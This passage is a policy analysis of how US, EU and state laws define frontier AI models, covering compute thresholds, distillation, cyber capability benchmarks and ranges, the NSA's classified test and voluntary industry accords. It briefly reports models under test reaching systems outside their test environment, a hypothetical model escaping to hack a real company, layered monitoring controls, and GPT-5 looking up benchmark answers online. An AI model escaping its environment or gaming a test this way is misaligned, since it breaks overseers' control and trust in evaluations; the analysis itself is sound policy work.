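Kaplan's disclosure also casts some doubt on the projections. Developers often publish too little for outsiders to calculate a model's compute. To find models above 10^25, Epoch AI looked for those that matched the benchmark scores of models known to exceed it, then estimated the candidates' compute. An estimate that assumes a strong model needed a typical amount of compute will be too high if the developer was unusually efficient. The real number of models above 10^26 in early 2027 may be lower than 30, and several of the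 best models may fall below that threshold.

In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill with a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. He later said that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading frontier models, and that the costs would favour well-funded laboratories over small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

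Four days after Sacks made those remarks, Kaplan's figures showed that the gap is much smaller for some frontier models. Any model trained with under 10^26 operations uses less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks's argument is stronger for future models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast that also relies mainly on Epoch's data, estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If some developers reach the frontier with 6×10^25 operations and others need 10^27, a threshold low enough to include the efficient developers will also include many mediocre models from the others.

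### Efficiency, distillation and computation during use

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take this much after *t* years:

compute needed = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

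Others use slower rates. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that efficiency often doubles every 16 months, which is about 1.7-fold a year. The difference between the two is large:

| Years from now | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed if efficiency doubles every 16 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | 5.9×10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | 3.5×10^25 |
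| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | 2.1×10^25 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the capability drops below the European threshold in about 15 months. At the slower rate, this takes more than four years. If the compute needed starts at the American threshold, it drops below that threshold almost at once at either rate. These figures are averages, and a newcomer that doesn't know the leading companies' methods would need more compute than the table shows.

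How a government should adjust the threshold depends on the law's purpose. A threshold meant to cover the few leading models should rise as the largest training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model that could, for example, help somebody attack a power grid should fall as efficiency improves. Because a fixed threshold does neither, critics can correctly object that 10^26 will cover too many models for the first purpose and too few for the second.

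Distillation makes the second problem worse. A smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model's answers instead of extracting good behaviour from raw text, so it can gain much of the teacher's ability with little compute. If training the teacher took 3×10^26 operations and training the student took 10^25, the teacher is a frontier model in California but the student generally isn't, because its training run is separate. New York's original law dealt with this case, but the amended version doesn't.

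The Center for Data Innovation lists distillation alongside quantization (storing the weights with less precision), pruning (removing some of the weights) and sparse upcycling (reusing a trained model's weights in a larger model that activates only part of itself for each token). The other three probably matter less than distillation under SB 53. A distilled model's compute count starts from zero, but the other techniques start from the original weights, and the law adds the compute used for later modifications to the original run's total. A developer that prunes its own frontier model therefore still has a frontier model.

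Training compute thresholds don't count the computation a model does when people use it. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better the longer they work. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, each token takes about 4×10^11 operations, not counting the extra computation needed for long texts. The 100 million tokens that the UK AI Security Institute allowed in its simulated attacks would therefore take about 4×10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of the 3.6×10^25 in the earlier training example. A user can thus get considerably more out of a model with an amount of compute that would be negligible in any legal total. A capability test can capture this gain, which training thresholds miss, only if the testers use as much compute on each attempt as a determined attacker would.

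### What compute tests do well

Compute does, however, correlate with benchmark performance, as Epoch points out, and even Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers can estimate compute before training, and nobody has to agree on a benchmark or on how hard testers should try. Compute therefore does very well on two of the criteria for California's yearly review, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, which are that determinations be early and simple.

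Compute is harder for outsiders to verify, a factor California's review must also consider. Outsiders had been overestimating the compute behind Claude models until Anthropic corrected them, although Rijo calls compute "easy to count and hard to fake". A regulator with access to a company's training logs and hardware records could check a reported total, but a journalist or competitor mostly can't. Revenue is easier to verify for listed companies, but it is a poor guide to capability.

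Compute works best as a first filter. Governments can't test every model in depth, and a compute threshold lets them exclude most without testing them. The threshold should be low, because a developer whose ordinary model exceeds it loses some time and money showing that the model is ordinary, while a dangerous model that falls below it may go unexamined until something goes wrong.

The EU uses its threshold roughly as a first filter. The threshold is lower than those in California, New York and Illinois, and exceptions can bring in models below it or exempt models above it. In the three states, the threshold alone determines which models count as frontier models. The first-filter argument is therefore a good defence of the EU law but a weak one of the state laws.

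### Powers to update the thresholds

Governments can update their thresholds as the technology changes. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds by delegated act and, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 had a similar provision, which let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that, to address opposition, amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. Amendments also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The committee had added the $100 million threshold that summer to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

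The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology said it would review only public comments received before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. Presumably the department can still consider the disclosure and will do so. But even if it recommended a lower threshold in January and the legislature passed one that took effect a year later, Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that the compute needed for a given capability would by then have fallen by another factor of six.

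The FRONTIER Act would allow faster changes to the threshold by regulation, but only to raise it. That restriction looks like a mistake now that frontier models are below the threshold, though it made some sense when the main worry was a growing number of ordinary models above it.

### Tests based on the company or on capability

Another option is to regulate companies for the scale of their AI work, whatever the size of each model. A company that spends billions on AI research may have powerful models in internal use that it never releases, and may produce dozens of distilled versions that a model-by-model test would miss. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, goes some way towards this. Compute above 10^26 is only one of its six measures of scale. The others are:

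- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year in AI research and development spending;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

The initiative would also create a state commission that could adjust the compute figure. Besides meeting the scale requirement, a company would have to develop or control AI systems above a capability threshold that the commission defines, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

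A company-based test would be much harder to escape by training efficiently, because an efficient developer may use little compute on its final run but probably still spends a lot on researchers and experiments. However, the test would miss a new company that distils a strong model for a few million dollars, since the company would be too small to qualify. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, there will be more such companies. Company-based rules therefore cover developers who advance the frontier better than those who follow a year or two behind.

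Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, recommends going further by setting baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If some duties applied to every company, the choice of threshold would matter less, but the objection about costs to small developers would be stronger.

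Definitions based on capability address the problem most directly. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI write one, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. Sexton also wants CAISI involved, as part of a single federal standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a definition that updates automatically. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, according to Rijo. This keeps the category small without anyone having to revise a threshold. But the definition is designed to identify models that surpass existing ones, so a cheap copy of last year's most dangerous model wouldn't qualify.

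AI companies have discussed a measure somewhere between compute and capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan, who welcomed the idea, points out that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at programming and science. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

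Someone also has to run any capability test, and a developer can't know the result before training the model. CAISI could not test 30 frontier models thoroughly on its small budget, let alone 200, so it would still need a cheap way to choose which models to examine first. For now, that probably means a compute threshold well below 10^26, with the power to require testing of models below it.

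## Definitions based on capability tests

A developer can't escape a capability test by training more efficiently, but different test designs pick out different models.

To define frontier models by capability, a government first chooses a harm, for example attacks on company networks. Testers can't have a model attack real companies, so they build tasks that represent the harm, such as taking over a simulated network with weaknesses in it. The government then sets a passing level, perhaps taking over the whole network in half of all attempts. It also has to decide which software tools and how many tokens the model gets, whether a person steers it, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. A pass is better evidence than a failure because it shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, while a model that fails may only have needed more time.

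Test results also depend on the human's role. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND (2026) describe an earlier RAND study in which people attempted hacking challenges with AI help. The help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models operate a computer themselves. The models solved every one in under an hour with little guidance. They were newer than the models in the first study, so removing the human explains only part of the change. Even so, a government relying on the first study would have been badly out of date by April 2026.

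### Section 3(a) of the June order

Section 3(a) of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War.

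The test covers only cyber harms. A model that was excellent at designing biological weapons but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify, although President Biden's 2023 definition covered both. IAPS, a think tank, points out that the order doesn't list the factors that will determine coverage. Section 3(a) has no compute threshold or revenue test, so a ten-person company could build a covered model. The word "maintain" suggests the drafters expected the agencies to keep updating the test.

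The order is less clear about what the NSA Director determines. Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, because that is what the previous sentence tells officials to determine. Section 3(b) lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model under development qualifies, but doesn't say who should answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as telling the Director both to set the threshold and to apply it to each model. The drafters probably meant this, since otherwise no specific official would designate models.

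The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the Director heads an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST. The order requires the agencies to consult NIST, through the Commerce Department, when they build the process, but NIST isn't on the list of those the Director must consult about the determination. CAISI, which is part of NIST and publishes its own cyber tests, therefore has no guaranteed say in the result.

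Breaking Defense (2026) notes that a developer can't opt out of assessment by the NSA and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, made the same complaint: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." The label is indeed involuntary, but the order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model. A developer that withheld one could probably avoid designation until release, when the NSA could get access like any other customer. Unlike the EU AI Act, section 3(a) has no procedure for contesting a designation, and the order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

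### What a cyber test measures

The NSA's benchmark is secret, but CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publish tests of the same kind of capability. These are the best available guide to what a classified test might contain.

The simplest tasks are capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a "flag", such as a short string of text, in a system with a security flaw, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve it. The AI Security Institute sorts its challenges into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. Claude Mythos Preview's 73% on expert tasks is an average over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. Each challenge tests a particular skill in isolation, so a high score doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack.

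Other tests start from a known flaw and measure how far the model can exploit it. In July 2026 the two governments' institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of the benchmark's 41 tasks is based on a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model first tries to reach the faulty code and crash the program, then to read and write memory, then to control what the program does next, and finally to run any code, which would let an attacker hijack the target.

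UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 an overall score of 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never reached the highest level of exploit development, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Whether Kimi K3 "can develop exploits" therefore depends on which level is required.

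The third kind of test, a cyber range, comes closest to a real attack. The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos was the first to finish, covers about 20 machines on four connected networks. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into one score, on which a difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

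ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points higher solves it 76% of the time, and one 400 points higher solves it 91% of the time, which is odds of 10 to 1. The NSA could set its threshold as a number on a scale like this. A single number is convenient, but it can hide how little testing it is based on. Kimi K3's score came only from ExploitBench because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run, so the score had a wide margin of error.

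### How the setup changes the result

Suppose a government had used The Last Ones as its definition, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Here is how five models would have done under two possible passing levels:

| Model | Attempts that finished the attack | Covered if one success is enough | Covered if half must succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | No | No |
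| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Yes | Yes |

The two versions of Mythos Preview are checkpoints, copies of a model's weights that the developer saves at different points. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the later result and warns that capabilities can jump without a new model release. A government that tests an early checkpoint may therefore clear a model that it would reject a few weeks later.

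The results of ten attempts also depend heavily on chance. A model that truly succeeds half the time will finish four or fewer of ten attempts in 38% of such tests, so it would often fall short of the stricter passing level. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole improvement in Mythos, though, because the later version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version had never finished it. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the first version got stuck in the ordinary office systems on the way, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

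Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. To compare models over time, AISI estimates how long a task would take a human expert and then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the result was 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI deliberately keeps the limit low because recent models otherwise succeed too often for the calculation to work. A low limit is useful for tracking progress, but it would be a poor choice for a legal threshold meant to reflect what attackers could do.

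Both institutes disabled the safeguards on the American models they tested, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The public versions are harder to misuse. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, a definition should probably rest on tests without safeguards, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request, and someone who stole the weights could try to remove the safeguards.

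The same model can perform very differently on different tests. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on the institute's hardest range, a better-protected network with no planted way in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

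GPT-6 Astra did less well on FrontierCyber, a test by the company Irregular that uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none at the top level, "elite". The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the human labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. If the NSA set its threshold at solving the hardest level, the definition would cover GPT-6 Astra on a test like Zero Energy but not on one like FrontierCyber.

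Passing levels also go out of date. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to SecurityWeek, whereas the best models in the July report had reached the top of the ladder on only about half the tasks. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 8 hours should take almost two years. Mythos Preview reached 8 hours in little more than six months, solving all six of the institute's longest tasks every time, even with the token limit. Six tasks is a small sample, but the trend is hard to doubt. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in a Stanford report that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

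A threshold that the NSA set in the summer of 2026 may therefore already cover every new model from the leading companies. Developers can't easily stay below it by leaving hacking out of the training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

### The August framework's definition

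The White House hasn't published the August framework, so outsiders know its definition only from reporters' sources. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and carries national security risks. The sources said neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question nobody had publicly answered.

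Unlike the cyber test in section 3(a) of the order, this definition could include biological weapons, because it refers to "national security risk". It also uses the term "state-of-the-art", which compares a model with its rivals, much as the 2023 voluntary commitments did, while the order calls for a threshold. Suppose a company finishes a closed model in December 2026 that hacks as well as Mythos Preview did in April. A threshold based on Mythos Preview would cover the new model. The framework may not, because the Astra models are much better and the new model therefore isn't state of the art, even though it could do as much damage as Mythos Preview.

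The reports don't explain how the framework's definition fits with the NSA's threshold. Axios' sources said that various officials would take part in the review instead of a single office, and that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan focuses on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Because these terms are so loose, officials may in practice be starting with a short list of companies and then deciding which of their models to cover.

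The exclusion of open-weight models is the most definite part of the definition. It is practical because nobody can limit early access to a model that anyone can download. Open models are also slightly behind closed ones at hacking. In July AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry found a similar gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI.

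AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, though neither finished the institute's hardest range. Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model from June, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking abilities about half a year after the government reviews a closed one.

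The exclusion probably changes little for Chinese models, because Moonshot was unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. It matters more for an American company that plans to release its weights, because the government would examine a closed model but not an open one. This seems backwards, since testing before release is most valuable when the release can't be undone. CAISI can still test open models without the framework, as it did with GLM-5.2, which it found about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. But if CAISI tests a model only after the weights are out, it can do little with the result except warn defenders.

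### The dispute over classification

Test questions are worth keeping secret because a detailed set of tasks with working solutions could teach attackers. Developers could also train on it, deliberately or by accident, until the score was no longer a good measure of capability. NIST reports that when CAISI ran the 40 tasks of Cybench, a published hacking benchmark, it found three instances of GPT-5 solving a task by looking up the answer online, one of OpenAI's o3 doing so, and none for the other models it checked. These numbers are small, but a search during the test is easy to see in the records, while it is much harder to tell whether a model has already seen the answers in training.

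The argument against keeping the threshold secret is that nobody outside the government can tell where it is. Tech Policy Press contrasts the "classified yardstick" with the published criteria for drugs and vehicles. A start-up that adapts a model to look for security holes and sells access to it online can add up its training compute to learn roughly where it stands under California's law, but it can't work out where it stands under the June order, however carefully it tests. It can ask the government, but a company that the White House hasn't briefed on the framework may not know how. Outside researchers can't say whether the threshold is too high or too low, and a developer that suspects unfair treatment has nothing to compare its own result with.

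The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the tasks, while the complaints about it mostly concern the threshold. A government can hide the tasks and still publish a description of the threshold. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a description such as "takes over a simulated company network in half of its attempts." CAISI and AISI already publish more than that, including scores for named models, while keeping some of their benchmarks private. A company that knew the threshold might try to stop just short of it, but the framework is voluntary, so a company that wants to avoid review can decline to take part.

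De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a compromise that uses a public screen to decide which models undergo classified tests. The screen would be based on compute or capability, similar to the published metrics in export controls. Most developers could see at once that their models weren't covered, and the NSA would test the remaining models. A compute screen could still miss efficiently trained models, and a screen based on public benchmarks would need frequent updates.

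The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about mistakes. Because the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, no outside technical expert can catch an error. The federation proposes involving federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would take extra time and wouldn't tell a start-up where the threshold is, but the worry about errors is realistic. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra had a setup error, which readers can allow for because the institute's findings are public. If a classified test had the same error, a developer might never find out why its model was covered.

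### Precursor traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, also defines AI systems by their capabilities. The bill, which Congress hasn't passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of its listed "precursor" traits. The list is public, and the bill covers superintelligence in general rather than hacking.

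A mistake in Congress's definition would also do much more harm than one in the NSA's. If the NSA sets its threshold too low, a participating developer may have to wait up to 30 days before sharing an ordinary model with its partners. If Congress describes a precursor trait too broadly, such a model becomes illegal. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

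Publishing a trait doesn't determine how to test for it. A hypothetical law might ban any system able to break into a well-defended network without human help. A prosecutor could point to GPT-6.2 Astra's unbroken record on Zero Energy, and OpenAI could answer that no security team was defending the network and that the model had a head start. Unless the law specified a test and a passing level, a court would have to choose them after the developer had built the model.

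## How governments choose developers to work with

Before a model goes on sale, a government can usually test it only if the developer provides it. US developers have become partners by signing testing agreements with CAISI, attending a White House briefing, and signing an accord that one of them drafted. Other governments have collected public pledges from groups of companies, while the EU lets any developer of general-purpose models sign its code of practice.

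### CAISI's testing agreements

The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each is a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do but usually isn't legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

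NIST presented the agreements as a continuation of President Biden's 2023 executive order and of the voluntary commitments that seven companies made in July 2023 and eight more made that September. NIST did not say why it started with these two companies, though they may have been the quickest to agree.

The agreements continued after Biden's order ended, but CAISI renegotiated them. In May 2026 a spokesperson said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" and "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new terms reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and President Trump's AI Action Plan. NIST has published only summaries of the agreements, so outsiders can't compare the old and new terms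 in detail. But the emphasis of its announcements has clearly moved from mostly safety research and feedback to the companies in 2024 to national security and the state of international competition in AI in 2026. NIST also left out the British institute in 2026, though this probably means little, since CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3 together two months later.

The 2026 announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can examine their models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

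The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which could help a developer whose staff don't know how foreign intelligence services break into networks. An official with a security clearance could check whether a model has produced a method that the government considers secret, although the developer might learn only that there is a problem, not what it is.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. If it did them all after signing the first agreements, it averaged about two a month. NIST didn't break the total down by company or say how many evaluations came before release, so the total is better evidence that the arrangement works at all than that it covers every important model.

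How a company gets an agreement is less clear. NIST has a web page where organisations can express interest in working with CAISI, but it hasn't said whether the five partners applied or CAISI approached them, and the announcements include no selection criteria. Being at the frontier can't have been the only criterion, because Sexton's list of frontier models from that same month includes Meta's Muse Spark, yet NIST had announced no agreement with Meta. NIST did have an agreement with Microsoft, which had no model on the list.

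### The August briefing

The June order directed officials to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers", without naming any. The White House set no minimum size for taking part and no list of eligible companies, so in principle any developer can ask whether its model is covered and offer it for review. But a developer needs to know the terms before it can sensibly do that, and the White House has explained them only to the companies it briefed.

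That briefing took place in Washington on 4 August 2026. Citing people familiar with the meeting, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as attendees, along with "a variety of smaller companies". She doesn't name Google, Amazon or xAI, but her list is incomplete, so they may still have been invited or attended. Without the names of the smaller companies, we also can't tell what separated the companies officials invited from those they didn't.

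A White House official told Semafor that the framework had been completed on schedule by 1 August, but Forlini describes a meeting to review the current draft. Both accounts could be right if officials had a complete text and were still willing to change it.

The leading companies seem to have learned little about the framework in advance. Semafor's sources said on the day that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details, though some of them could still have commented on earlier drafts or discussed the main ideas with officials. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a much better idea of what to expect than companies that had never been through a government review. The government had worked with all three on new models that summer, and Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror those reviews.

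Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Suppose a 30-person start-up has built a model that is very good at finding software flaws and owns little else. To take part, it would have to give the government access to the model without knowing how long officials may keep it, which agencies may use it or who pays if somebody steals the weights. The June order requires "appropriate" protection for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but the start-up would want to know what officials consider appropriate. It could write to the government and might get a full answer, whereas Microsoft's lawyers were able to ask at the briefing.

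Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". Forlini notes that the administration's reason could be national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else. Even national security would hardly justify hiding the contract terms from an American company that might want to join.

### The September accord

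Selection for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence worked almost in reverse, because a company proposed the commitments and recruited others before the president signed. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, combines reporting by Semafor and Politico. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and circulated a draft. Huang helped gather support, and two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials also helped shape the text before executives met Trump for lunch at the White House on 29 September.

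Six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon didn't, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. The reports don't give the companies' reasons. Microsoft seems unlikely to have opposed working with the government, since it had signed with CAISI less than five months earlier.

The accord is a single page plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

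1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
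4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The clause on unintended hacking covered a kind of incident that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed, in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment.

Suppose a model meant to attack a simulated network finds a way onto the internet and breaks into a real company. The monitoring in the first layer should detect this, and the internal team should find out if it didn't. The external auditor should notice if the internal team is covering up or doing sloppy work, and the board committee should make sure somebody fixes the problem. This structure is sensible and similar to how banks manage risk, but how well it works depends largely on what the auditors are allowed to see.

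The accord creates no legal duties, and Stan notes that it has no penalties or timeline. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", as did Zuckerberg. David Sacks, by contrast, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. So the government got a public promise to point to after a summer of bad incidents, and the companies got the president's approval to regulate themselves, at least for now.

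A company can sign the accord without showing the government anything, since the external evaluator can be a private firm and none of the four layers gives officials access to a model. This may help explain how Meta could be the accord's main author without having been among CAISI's announced partners in May. The accord and CAISI's testing are complementary, since CAISI tests what a model can do and the accord mostly covers how a company manages itself.

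In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called a voluntary commitment by the White House and leading companies, apparently the same accord, "in many ways a positive step". He thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One of them is how the companies were chosen. Nothing in the reports suggests that officials invited applications or that a developer who wasn't at the lunch could have signed that day.

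### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

The accord's title can mislead readers because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers and AI companies usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses humans at nearly everything, and the term has roughly the same meaning in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

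Executive Order 14434 renames AI "Super Intelligence" without changing its legal meaning. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. The new term therefore applies even to a spam filter, which predicts whether a message is junk. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and presidential orders keep their wording, so the June order still uses the term "covered frontier model".

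The definition may still change. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, even though Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy". The new term does not help developers work out whether the government regards their models as frontier models.

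### The Seoul commitments

The accord had an international predecessor. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) that 16 organisations had made a common set of promises about frontier AI. The signatories were much more varied than the White House group. Besides the large American developers, they included Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations joined later.

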